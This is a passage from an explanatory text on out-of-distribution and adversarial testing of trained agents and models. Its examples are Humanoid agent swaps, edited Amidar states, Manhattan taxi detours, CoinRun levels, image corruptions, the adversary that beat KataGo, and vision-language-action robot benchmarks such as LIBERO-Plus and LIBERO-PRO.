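Witty and colleagues proposed agent swaps, which use other trained agents in place of people. A swap misses a weakness if the two agents play alike. Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, used the idea on a much larger scale. They trained 160 agents to move simulated robots, ten for each combination of four training methods and four robot bodies. Every agent took over in the middle of other agents' best runs. The original agents could nearly always carry on from these points, so the robot was rarely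 already bound to fall when the new agent took over.

On the two-legged Humanoid, agents trained with PPO fell 3.9% of the time when they continued from their own states and 81.6% of the time when they took over from other PPO agents. For Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a method that encourages varied actions during training, the rate rose from 0.9% to 38.0%. Individual agents varied widely around these averages. The four-legged Ant is much harder to tip over, and agents failed in no more than about 10% of takeovers for any combination of methods.

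Lan and colleagues saw that each Humanoid agent kept its balance by holding its upper body in a particular posture. The postures differed even between agents trained by the same method, so an agent taking over from another had to correct an unfamiliar posture without falling. Although the robot and the floor were unchanged, many agents had learned to stay upright only in their own way of running and could not do so when they started from another agent's.

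Training from more varied starting states reduced the problem. Lan and colleagues began some training runs from states the agent had visited earlier in training, favoring those where it now predicted the least reward. When SAC agents trained this way took over from ordinary SAC agents, the Humanoid failure rate fell from 38.0% to 5.8%. In most of the other combinations it fell by at least a factor of three, and normal performance did not drop.

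### Editing the hidden state: the Amidar experiment

Waiting, sticky actions and takeovers all produce states that somebody can reach by playing. To produce an unreachable state, the tester has to edit the game's hidden state, which is the program's record of where everything is. The original Atari emulators made this impractical, so *ToyBox* (2018) rebuilt the games as editable programs. HackAtari later found a way to edit the originals. Edits can also fail without the tester noticing. *Toybox* (2019) points out that moving an enemy in Amidar has no lasting effect if the game reads enemy positions from a timetable, because the enemy jumps back to its scheduled place at the next step.

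Witty and colleagues built their own editable copy of Amidar, in which filling one line segment cut an agent's reward about tenfold. Beyond this illustrative example, the full study tested a DQN with several later improvements, trained for about 50 million actions, in a range of off-policy and unreachable states.

In the off-policy tests, the agent took over after 100, 200 and so on up to 900 steps. It took over from one of four people, from another trained agent, or from itself after 10 or 20 random actions. Random actions in mid-game are easy to add to almost any environment, but they may end the game before the test begins or leave the agent in a state it would have reached anyway. All three methods change several things at once, so you can't tell from a failure which change mattered.

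Each edit changed one thing before play began. The researchers also trained a new agent for each edited game. The table compares each new agent's reward with the ordinary agent's reward in the ordinary game.

| Edit | Reward of an agent trained on the edit |
|---|---|
| Add one vertical line segment | 94% |
| Shift one enemy 1 to 20 steps along its path | 74% |
| Remove one to four enemies | 14% |
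| Fill one to four line segments | 77% |
| Move the player's starting position | 90% |

The ordinary agent did worst when the researchers filled segments or moved its start. It mostly stood still, and the game often ended before it had completed a single segment. Agents trained on those two edits reached 77% and 90% of the normal reward, so the ordinary agent's failure came from what it had learned. Agents trained with enemies removed reached only 14%, which is puzzling because fewer enemies should make the game safer. Their training may have gone wrong, and their score is not a useful standard for that edit.

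The agent also overestimated how much reward it would collect in both the off-policy and the unreachable states, whereas its errors in normal play were small and balanced around zero. The overestimates were largest where it did worst, so a drop in predicted reward would not have been a reliable warning. Lan and colleagues found predicted reward more useful in their robots. A SAC agent on the Humanoid predicted an average reward of 590 in its own states. In states taken from other SAC agents, it predicted 305 where it went on to succeed and 103 where it went on to fall. Even these lower predictions may have been too high.

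Witty and colleagues also looked for training changes that would help. Smaller networks did slightly better on some edits, and training until the normal score stopped improving made the agent slightly worse on unfamiliar states. Starting every training game with 50 random moves helped most. It nearly doubled the reward from human starts and on all five edits, and the agent beat the ordinary one in every condition, including the normal game. So much of the brittleness came from narrow experience during training.

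The study covers one game and one family of agents from 2018. Later HackAtari tests found similar failures in other games and agents, but systems trained on far more varied data can do better. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a network to copy the moves of Stockfish, a very strong chess program, on more than 500 million positions. They then tested it on positions that normal chess cannot produce. When the back-row pieces were shuffled at the start of the game, 97% of its moves were legal. On boards with up to 15 white knights (a real game allows at most ten), 90% were legal.

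A lookup table would have had no entry for any of these boards, so the network had learned rules that apply beyond its training positions. But it picked one of Stockfish's three best moves only 50% of the time in the shuffled openings and 4% on the knight boards, compared with 79% in ordinary positions. Some of this drop may not be a loss of skill, because openings often have many moves that are about equally good, and a good move outside Stockfish's top three counts as a miss.

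### Forced detours in Manhattan

Testers can also interfere repeatedly while the agent is on its way to a goal. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this to transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They had trained the transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan, each written as a line of text giving the origin, the destination and every turn. The models learned to predict the next turn, and by repeating this they could produce a whole route between two points they had not seen paired before.

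Vafa and colleagues trained three models, each on a different set of routes. The first set contained the shortest route between each pair of points, the second contained shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths, and the third contained random walks that ended at the destination. Without interference, nearly all the turns were legal and at least 96% of the complete routes were valid. The model trained on the first set found the shortest route 97% of the time.

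Then, with some probability at each turn, the researchers replaced the model's choice with a random legal turn that still allowed it to reach the destination within the 100-turn limit. The table gives the share of routes that were still valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
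| Random wanderings | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The shortest routes in the training data average about 38 turns. If each turn has a 1% chance of a detour, roughly two-thirds of rides will have none. About that share of the model's routes stayed valid, which suggests a single detour usually made a route invalid. The training data never showed a taxi straying from the best route, so the model had no examples of getting back on course.

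The random walks included many odd turns, and the model trained on them handled all but the heaviest interference. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in the board game Othello. A model trained on artificially generated games kept making legal moves after it was forced to make particular moves, while a model trained on championship games failed immediately. As with the random opening moves in Amidar, more varied training made the models more robust.

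Vafa and colleagues concluded that none of the taxi models had a coherent map of Manhattan. The map they drew from the random-wandering model's routes contained impossible streets and flyovers. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, re-examined the released models and replicated the behaviour, but they explained it differently and reached a different conclusion about the random-wandering model. When they repeated the hardest version of the test, which forces the model's least favoured legal turn 75% of the time, the random-wandering model completed 63.1% of rides (51% in the original study), and the other two completed 0.0% and 0.2%.

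Beckmann and colleagues could read the taxi's current position from the random-wandering model's internal activity with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of intersections. They could also usually recover which intersection each legal turn led to. To check that the model used this information, they altered the internal signal for the taxi's position so that it indicated a different intersection next to the destination. In 93% of 200 trials, the model then chose the turn that would have been right from that intersection, which shows that it had learned a good map and was using it.

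The model failed because it lost track of where the taxi was on the map. Repeated detours push the taxi away from its destination, so it may have made 40 turns and still have at least 20 to go. Such states made up 32.3% of the states in the detour test, compared with 0.4% in rides like those used in training. In these states, the internal signal for the taxi's position is weaker, and the model sometimes chooses a turn that would be legal only at another intersection. Strengthening the correct signal after every turn raised the completion rate from 63.1% to 71.9%.

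Beckmann and colleagues could read the position of the model trained on shortest routes to the same standard at only 12.7% of intersections, and they found much weaker evidence that it had learned how the streets connect. Forced detours clearly distinguished this model from the random-wandering model, but working out why each one failed required examining their internals.

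## Choosing changes the agent was not trained to withstand

Witty and colleagues made their Amidar agent more robust by starting its training games with 50 random moves. Random opening moves then became a less informative test of that agent, because it had trained on them.

Suppose the delivery robot's developer learns that it fails when its start moves, and retrains it from every square on the floor, leaving the drop-off point where it was. The retrained robot passes every shifted-start test. It may have learned to navigate, or it may have memorised a separate route for each of the 99 starting squares. The developer can still find out which by moving the drop-off point, but no longer by moving the start.

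Selecting agents by a test has much the same effect as training on it. A developer who trains fifty robots on grey carpet and keeps the one that does best on blue has selected for performance on blue carpet, even though none of the robots practised on it. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that deliberately uses this effect. The agents, which control simulated robots, train only under standard physics, but the method adjusts their reward according to how well they do when two physical quantities are multiplied by a factor between 0.1 and 3. Scaling those quantities by some other factor would still be a reasonable test of the finished agent, but it would reveal little about how the agent handles changes that played no part in its development.

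A held-out perturbation is a kind of change that the developer excludes from both training and selection. Holding out only particular examples is a weaker precaution, because a robot trained on thirty carpet colours has practised coping with changes in carpet colour, even if the thirty-first is new to it.

### Four ways of being new

Suppose the robot trained with parcels of 1 to 5 kg on grey and blue carpets, and the heavier parcels happened to appear only on grey carpet.

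| Choice | Example | What a pass counts against |
|---|---|---|
| New sample from the training range | A parcel of 3.7 kg, a weight it has not carried before | Memorising individual deliveries |
| Value beyond the range | A parcel of 8 kg | A response that works only between practised values |
| New combination of familiar values | A heavy parcel on blue carpet | Using one factor to predict another |
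| New kind of change | A smear on the camera lens | Relying on something that training never varied |

These are not ordered by difficulty. A faint smear may be new in kind but have no effect on what the robot does, while an 8 kg parcel may be too heavy for its motor.

New combinations of conditions are easy to overlook because each condition is familiar on its own. In the next example, the robot starts on the left or the right, the carpet is grey or blue, and a trolley either blocks the usual route or is absent. Training included four of the eight possible deliveries. One policy checks for the trolley, while the other takes a detour whenever the carpet is blue.

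| Start | Carpet | Trolley | In training? | Looks for the trolley | Detours on blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Grey | Absent | Yes | Delivers | Delivers |
| Right | Grey | Absent | Yes | Delivers | Delivers |
| Left | Blue | Present | Yes | Delivers | Delivers |
| Right | Blue | Present | Yes | Delivers | Delivers |
| Left | Grey | Present | No | Delivers | Hits the trolley |
| Right | Grey | Present | No | Delivers | Hits the trolley |
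| Left | Blue | Absent | No | Delivers | Delivers after a needless detour |
| Right | Blue | Absent | No | Delivers | Delivers after a needless detour |

Both policies have a clean score of 100%. The second policy scores 50% on the four missing combinations, but a tester who tried only blue carpets without a trolley would see no drop in its score.

The problem can remain even when every pair of values occurs in training. Suppose the four training deliveries had been left-grey-absent, left-blue-present, right-grey-present and right-blue-absent. Each carpet and each start now appears both with and without the trolley. But the carpet and the start together still determine whether the trolley is there, so a network could learn to infer its presence from those two without detecting the trolley itself. Covering every combination also quickly becomes difficult as factors are added. Ten factors with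 five values each give 9,765,625 combinations, and training can easily include every value while missing most of them.

### New levels of the same game

Games that generate their own levels provide an almost endless supply of new ones for testing. In CoinRun, a character starts at the far left of a level and must reach a coin at the far right without touching any obstacle. A seed number determines each level. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained some agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and others on an unlimited supply, then tested them all on new levels. The table gives success rates on the training levels and then on the new levels, averaged over five repetitions.

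| Training levels | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% → 67% | 99% → 67% |
| 500 | 98% → 71% | 99% → 80% |
| 4,000 | 90% → 78% | 98% → 96% |
| 16,000 | 89% → 88% | 98% → 98% |
| Unlimited | 91% → 90% | 98% → 98% |

With 100 levels to learn from, agents with either network solved nearly all of them but failed a third of the new ones. This gap between training and new levels shrank as the number of training levels grew. For the smaller network, it shrank by about 31 points between 100 and 16,000 levels, but 10 of those points came from a falling score on the training levels, so the change in the gap overstates how much the agents improved on new ones. Other tasks needed far more training levels. In randomly generated mazes, the gap was still 12 points after training on 16,000 mazes and disappeared only at about 128,000.

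Procgen, a set of 16 games built on the same principle, gave similar results. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. They also trained agents on one fixed sequence of levels, in which a failure ended the run, much as in an ordinary Atari game. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels but rarely got past the twentieth. When the researchers put levels in a random order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing they could use on levels in general.

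A small gap can also mean that the agent is bad at both sets of levels, so it helps to compare its scores with those of random play. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, did this for eight of the games, using fairly short training runs on 200 levels. In Heist, agents averaged 2.88 on new levels and random play averaged 3.15, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Longer training raised the score on the training levels to 6.94, compared with 3.54 for random play, but didn't improve the score on new levels. In Miner, the result depended on how the agent chose actions from its network's output. It scored 5.93 on new levels when it sampled actions according to the network's probabilities, but 0.60 when it always took the most likely action, which is worse than the 1.17 from random play.

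New levels from the same generator share any features that the generator never varies. In CoinRun, the coin was always at the far right, so testing on new levels could not show whether an agent was heading for the coin or for the right-hand edge. Researchers later moved the coin to find out.

### Values beyond the practised range

Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguished new samples within a range of values from samples outside it. They used six simulated control tasks, such as keeping a pole upright on a cart or making a one-legged robot hop forward, and gave each task three versions. Physical quantities keep their default values in the fixed version, vary within a range around those defaults in the random version, and take values on either side of that range in the extreme version. A pendulum's length, for example, is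 1 in the fixed version, between 0.75 and 1.25 in the random one, and either 0.5 to 0.75 or 1.25 to 1.5 in the extreme one.

Agents trained with PPO succeeded 78% of the time when they trained and tested on the fixed version, 71% when they trained and tested on the random version (interpolation), and 48% in extrapolation. For A2C, another standard training method, the three figures were 78%, 77% and 64%. These are averages, and results varied widely between tasks. On the hopping robot, PPO succeeded 86% of the time on the fixed version, 40% in interpolation and 10% in extrapolation. A2C balanced the pole every time in interpolation and 94% of the time in extrapolation.

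The extrapolation score is hard to interpret. It is the geometric mean of three success rates: from fixed training to random tests, from fixed training to extreme tests, and from random training to extreme tests. Two of the three come from agents that had no varied training. The researchers also chose the ranges by hand so that an agent trained on the fixed version would struggle in the random version and fail in the extreme one, and some extreme settings are physically harder, such as a very long, light pole. The study also trained and tested agents on the extreme version, which would show how much of the drop in success comes from difficulty, but it left those results out of its three summary scores.

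EPOpt, which trains mainly on the agent's worst episodes, raised PPO's extrapolation score from 48% to 59%. With A2C, it usually failed to learn even the fixed version. Packer and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on varied conditions generally worked better than the specialised methods they tried.

It is still easy to find programs that fill in a pattern better than they extend it. *SURFACEBENCH* (2025) tests programs that look for the equation behind a set of points on a surface. It has them fit their equations to inputs between −5 and 5, then tests them on inputs just outside that range. Programs that did well inside the range often did much worse outside it.

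### Practising one kind of change and meeting another

The most careful studies of how much training on one kind of change helps with others come from image recognition. Developers often add altered copies of pictures to the training data, a technique called augmentation, and then test the network on pictures with blur, noise or artificial fog. They normally exclude these corruptions from training.

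Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, showed that leaving a change out of training is not enough, because training on similar changes can prepare a network for it. They trained networks without motion blur and tested them on blurred pictures. Networks trained with geometric changes did much better than one trained on clean pictures, while those trained with colour changes did no better. The geometric changes included overlaying shifted copies of a picture, which looks a lot like blur.

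To measure such resemblances, the researchers used the internal activity of a network trained in the ordinary way. Let f̂(x) be the activity in its last hidden layer for picture x. They represent a change t by its average effect on that activity:

f(t) = average over pictures of [f̂(t(x)) − f̂(x)].

The distance between an augmentation method and a corruption is then the distance from the corruption's average f to the nearest of many sampled augmentations. Using the nearest sample makes sense because a network can benefit from just a few relevant examples. Across 512 combinations of augmentations, smaller distances went with fewer errors, and the rank correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions tested.

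Mintun and colleagues then made 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least like those in the standard test. They used a network trained with only default augmentation to match the new set's difficulty to that of the standard test. The table shows error rates for some of the methods.

| Training | Standard corruptions | Dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Default augmentation only | 58.1% | 57.7% |
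| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% |

Patch Gaussian, which adds patches of random noise, cut errors by 8.8 points on the standard test but by only 1.1 on the new one. AugMix, which mixes several kinds of change and looks equally good on the standard test, kept more than half of its improvement on the new one. Mintun and colleagues recommend splitting the kinds of corruption into training, validation and test sets, as researchers already do with pictures.

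Game-playing agents also turn out to be sensitive to changes they have not practised. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, slightly altered the screen in Atari games and measured the loss as

(clean score − altered score) ÷ (clean score − lowest possible score).

In Bank Heist, shifting the picture one pixel along each axis lowered an ordinarily trained agent's score on this measure by 98.5%, and rotating the picture 1.4 degrees lowered it by 99.7%.

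Korkmaz also tested agents that had been through adversarial training, which penalises a network if some tiny change to the pixels could alter its preferred action. When each type of change was applied at one fixed strength, most of them ruined the performance of both adversarially and ordinarily trained agents in Bank Heist and Pong. However, one adversarially trained agent did far better than the ordinary one on a blurred Bank Heist screen, where its performance fell by 0.3% instead of 98%. The evidence against adversarial training comes from a second experiment, which varied the strength. Across a wide range of brightness settings, the adversarially trained agent lost nearly all of its performance, while the ordinary agent lost hardly any. Korkmaz concludes that ordinary training gives the more robust policies. Together, the two experiments better support a narrower conclusion, that protection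 against tiny pixel changes doesn't reliably extend to changes in brightness or rotation and can make agents more vulnerable to them.

These findings are a few years old, but augmentation is still a dominant way of making image networks withstand corruption, according to *Suppress and Diversify* (2026). Researchers now also ask the same question about language models trained to act in software environments. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), agents trained by reward in one environment usually improved a little in others, but much less than in their own. Some got worse. After training on BabyAI, a world of simple grid tasks, models with 7 billion parameters fell from 28.59 to 10.25 on WebShop, a simulated online shop. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) likewise finds that such training greatly improves performance in the training environment and often reduces it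 elsewhere.

Training on combined environments seems to help models generalize. *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (2026) compares a small language model trained on individual reasoning environments with one trained on tasks composed from several of them. The model trained on individual environments gained reward faster throughout training, but the other did better on tasks outside the training environments, so a developer who looked only at training reward would have chosen the model that generalized worse.

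### Checking that a change is really new

A language model is pretrained on so much text that an environment left out of reward training may still be familiar to it. BabyAI and WebShop are both public, so that text may have included descriptions of them, or even solutions. Image models have a similar problem, because photographs from the web include blur and heavy compression. An older corruption test may therefore contain nothing unusual for a network trained on billions of them. *LAION-C* (2025) is an out-of-distribution benchmark made for models trained at that scale.

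A tester who has the training data can search it for items close to the test, for instance by looking for long runs of shared words. A match is good evidence that the test is not new. Finding no match is weaker evidence that it is new, because the search may miss a translation or a paraphrase. Outsiders usually cannot search commercial models' training data.

A test can resemble the training data even when it contains no copies of it. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) examines programs that detect malicious instructions to language models. When tested on held-out examples from the datasets it had trained on, a typical detector ranked a random malicious instruction above a random harmless one 99.7% of the time. This fell to 91.2% when the researchers left each dataset in turn out of training and tested on that. Examples from one dataset share patterns of wording and formatting, which a detector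 can learn.

Some tests that researchers call out-of-distribution really measure interpolation. *Mixture Data for Training Cannot Ensure Out-of-distribution Generalization* (2023) finds that, within benchmarks of this kind, models did well on test data that fell between the sets they had trained on but failed when the shift was large. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (Li, Rubungo and colleagues, 2024) tests predictions about materials after leaving a chemical element, or a whole row or column of the periodic table, out of the training data. Leaving out an element's entire column is probably the more demanding test, because a single missing element may still have close chemical relatives in the training data.

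Testers can estimate how far a change is from the training conditions by measuring distance in a network's internal representation, as Mintun and colleagues did. They need the network and some idea of what training included, but not the original data. The measure can be wrong: it predicted errors poorly for changes in brightness and rated two conceptually similar kinds of speckled noise as far apart. Using the tested agent's own network is also risky. A robot that replays twelve moves may have no internal record of where the drop-off point is, in which case moving the point would register as no change.

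Testers can avoid some of this guesswork by generating the variants after training. CoinRun has about 4.3 billion possible seeds, and an agent with an unlimited supply of levels met about 2 million of them, so the chance that it has already seen a random test level is roughly 1 in 2,000. Testers can be similarly confident that training data made of real games doesn't contain positions that the rules make impossible, like the chess boards with 15 white knights. But a new level from the generator used in training still comes from the same distribution as the training levels.

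Private variants stay new for longer, provided the developer learns little about them. If a developer submits twenty versions of an agent and releases the one with the highest score, they have used the private test to choose the agent. Limiting submissions and occasionally replacing the variants slows this down.

### Sampling changes or searching for the worst one

Testers can sample variants from a stated range of situations to estimate how often an agent fails (its average-case performance), or search for the situation in which it performs worst (its worst case). The two can differ enormously. An agent that fails in one game in a million has only about a 1% chance of failing at least once in ten thousand sampled games, but an opponent who knows how to cause the failure can do it every time.

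Tests can search for failures more or less directly. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tests networks trained on lists of chess moves. The mildest test plays random legal moves against the network. Another plays the legal move to which the network assigns the lowest probability, as in the Manhattan detours, which leads to unfamiliar positions without aiming for an error. The most direct test looks for the move after which the network is most likely to reply illegally.

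#### Beating a superhuman Go program

The best-known result of this kind concerns Go, in which two players take turns placing stones and capture groups by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself. It uses a neural network to suggest moves and searches through possible continuations. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move. At 4,096 visits, it is much stronger than the best human players.

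In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. The adversary played against frozen copies of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. It could query KataGo's network for its response to any position, but it could not see the network's weights. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

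The first adversary learned to make KataGo, playing without search, pass too early and lose on points. The researchers blocked this with a rule about when KataGo may pass, then trained a second adversary. This one got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% until shortly before the capture, sometimes until the move before.

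This second adversary was trained with about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 97% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. More search helped KataGo, but it still lost 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. The adversary plays Go badly enough to lose to human amateurs, so it must have beaten KataGo by exploiting a particular weakness.

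People can exploit the same weakness. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the method from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as the researchers know, none of them had exploited this weakness, so ordinary play was evidently a poor way to find it.

#### Three attempts at defence

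KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions in which a ring was forming. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it found a slightly different way to exploit rings and won 47% of games against the retrained KataGo at 4,096 visits.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) studied this defence after it had run for longer, along with two other defences. A newly trained adversary that used larger, oblong rings won 56% of games against KataGo's May 2024 version at 65,536 visits. Another adversary exploited a weakness unrelated to rings, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason, though this worked less well when KataGo searched more.

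The second defence ran for nine rounds. In each, KataGo trained against the latest adversary, and the adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. The final defender beat all the earlier adversaries, but the last adversary still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. A separate adversary, trained outside these rounds with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so the defence did give some protection.

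For the third defence, the researchers replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer to test whether the old design caused the weakness. The new program played at about the level of top humans but still lost 78% of games to an adversary trained against it, so the old design was not the cause, or at least not the only one. Tseng and colleagues suspect training by self-play, since a program that only faces its own style of play may never have to learn about rings.

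Both defences that trained KataGo on attacks taught it to stop those attacks, but it remained vulnerable to variations that a human would find no harder to handle. Testing such a defence on the old attack measures little more than whether the training worked. Tseng and colleagues treat a newly trained adversary as the real test, which in effect holds the attack out of the defence's training.

Searches of this kind may come to require less computation. Training one adversary for Go took hundreds or thousands of days of processor time. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, which looks for settings where agents fail when playing with or against others, and does not need a trained adversary.

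#### What a searched-for defeat says about ordinary skill

KataGo lost 97% of its games against this adversary, but its superhuman record against everyone else still counts. The losses do not show that it plays ordinary Go badly, because rings of this kind must be rare in games between normal opponents, or somebody would have noticed them. The losses also give no estimate of how often KataGo blunders in normal use, since the adversary went looking for blunders.

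Go is far too complicated for perfect play, so a strong enough search should find a losing line against any program. But this attack took much less compute to train than KataGo did, and a novice can learn to avoid the mistake it exploits after a short explanation. That is good evidence of a specific gap in what KataGo learned. It correctly judges whether most groups of stones will survive but misjudges large rings, so it has not learned the general rule.

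How much this matters depends on who chooses the positions. A student reviewing club games can rely on KataGo almost as much as before, but someone betting on it against anonymous opponents online cannot, because any of them may have learned the trick.

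## Testing robot policies with changes that should alter their behaviour

A Go program's goal is always to win, but many robots now take their goal from a written instruction. A tester can therefore change a robot's goal as well as its surroundings, and see whether its movements change to match.

The policy in such a robot is often a vision-language-action model, which maps camera images and a written instruction to movements. Developers typically start with a network trained on pictures and text, train it further on recorded robot movements, and then fine-tune it on demonstrations of the tasks they want done. OpenVLA, an open model from 2024, learned from more than 970,000 robot recordings before fine-tuning. At each step it outputs seven numbers that control how the gripper moves, turns and closes.

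Researchers usually test these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles household objects. A typical instruction is to pick up the alphabet soup and place it in the basket. The standard evaluation has 40 tasks, in four suites of ten called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. The robot attempts each task from 50 starting states, for 2,000 attempts in all. The training data contain 50 human demonstrations of each task.

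LIBERO's test tasks are nearly the same as its training tasks. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a task by its instruction, its visual surroundings, its objects, their starting arrangement and the condition for success. LIBERO changes only the starting arrangement between training and testing, and the change is too small to see. A policy could therefore pass by recognising which of the 40 tasks it faces and replaying the matching movement, like the delivery robot with its twelve moves. Recent models' success rates of well over 90% don't rule this out.

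### Seven kinds of change

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on altered LIBERO tasks, changing one thing at a time. The tests moved the camera, changed the arm's starting pose, reworded the instruction, altered the lighting, replaced the background textures, or added noise such as blur and fog to the images. They also changed the layout by adding unfamiliar objects or moving the target. The table gives success rates for five of the models.

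| Model | Unchanged | Camera | Starting pose | Wording | Light | Background | Noise | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 1.1% | 4.1% | 26.8% | 4.4% | 25.3% | 19.3% | 31.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 81.5% | 85.8% | 92.4% | 76.7% | 77.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3% | 16.8% | 43.7% | 73.2% | 68.2% | 92.5% | 51.4% | 72.3% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 61.0% | 79.6% | 78.5% | 79.4% | 70.4% |
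| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 50.3% | 71.8% | 59.1% | 80.0% | 25.3% | 34.3% |

Fei and colleagues summarise the result as a fall from 95% to below 30% under modest changes to the camera or the starting pose. This describes the worst cases, since only one of the models that began near 95%, π0 from the company Physical Intelligence, fell below 30% under both changes. π0's low scores may also depend on how the researchers ran it. In a rerun on the finished benchmark, listed in *ΔWAM* (2026), π0 scored 61.0% with changed cameras and 40.8% with changed starting poses, compared with 13.8% and 6.0% originally.

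OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, did better partly because it has a second camera on the robot's wrist. The camera test moves only the fixed camera, so the wrist view stays useful. Without the wrist camera, the model's success rate under this test fell from 59.7% to 16.8%. The wrist camera also helps explain why lighting mattered so little to some models. When the researchers blacked out the fixed camera, three models still succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts. When they blacked out both cameras, success fell almost to zero.

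The layout scores combine two changes with different effects. For five of the models, adding unfamiliar objects made little difference, but success dropped sharply when the target moved. These models had apparently learned where the target usually stood, and clutter elsewhere did not interfere with that.

The LIBERO-Plus benchmark has 10,030 variants. Fei and colleagues began with 14,000 and removed those that all or most of their models could solve. This keeps the benchmark from being too easy, but a model's score therefore understates how often it would succeed on randomly chosen changes of the same kinds.

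### When a small drop means an ignored input

Rewording the instructions reduced success by 25 points on average, less than any other change except new backgrounds. OpenVLA-OFT lost only 15.6 points, even though some rewordings were demanding, such as calling a plate a "flat surface used for holding food". A small drop may mean that the model interprets language well, or that the instruction has little effect on its actions.

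To find out which, Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction. Its success rate hardly changed on the Object suite and fell substantially only on the Long suite, whose tasks have several steps. They then named a different target from the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, and changed the success condition to match. Success rates fell nearly to zero across the models they tried, and the models usually kept picking up the original object.

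Naming a new target in the instruction is a better test than leaving the instruction blank. A blank instruction has no correct response, so carrying out the usual task is not really a mistake. It shows that the picture alone is enough for the model to select the task it learned in that scene. With a new target, the usual task is wrong, so a policy that ignores the instruction will fail.

Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in a set of demonstrations of one task, putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When they replaced the salad dressing with alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the salad dressing, it closed its gripper on empty air where the bottle usually stood. When they typed "fdsgfdsgsd" instead of an instruction, it still fetched the salad dressing. These examples don't measure how often each error happens.

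The LIBERO-PRO benchmark supplies the counts. Some of its variants restyle the objects or reword the instruction, so the original movement still works. Others swap the positions of objects or assign a new task, so the robot has to move differently. (The benchmark also changes the surroundings, but not every model has been through that test.) Singh and Kanjilal (2026), in *RageVLA*, separate the two groups:

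| Model | Restyled objects and reworded instructions | Swapped positions and new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 95% | 0% |
| π0 | 90% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 96% | 11% |

LIBERO-PRO ranks models by their average score over all the variants. OpenVLA averages 52%, even though it fails every time the movement has to change. A reader who saw only the average might think OpenVLA copes with about half of the benchmark's changes.

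Even an average over one kind of change can hide large differences between objects. π0.5, the successor to π0, succeeds in about 17% of attempts on the Object suite when objects trade places. *RHO* (2026) breaks down the results for this suite by object and reports that π0.5 succeeded in every trial with the barbecue sauce, in 54% of trials with the butter, and in almost none with any other object. π0.5 may succeed with those two because their new positions resemble ones it trained on.

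Zhou and colleagues also moved the target gradually away from its usual place. OpenVLA and π0 failed completely beyond 0.2 units, and π0.5 beyond about 0.4. Their paper doesn't define the unit, but Singh and Kanjilal worked out from the benchmark's files that 0.1 units is 7 cm. In their own tests, π0.5 succeeded in 91% of trials when the target was moved 7 cm along one axis of the table, 60% at 14 cm, 40% at 21 cm and 11% at 28 cm. At 35 cm it failed every trial, including the half in which the arm could reach the target.

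Invariance tests alone would not have detected the problem with the delivery robot that replays twelve moves, and they don't detect it in these policies either. Each invariance test should come with a sensitivity test that changes the same input. For the instruction, if one test rewords the request, another should change the target. For vision, if one test changes the tablecloth, another should move the bottle.

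### Every instruction from the same starting state

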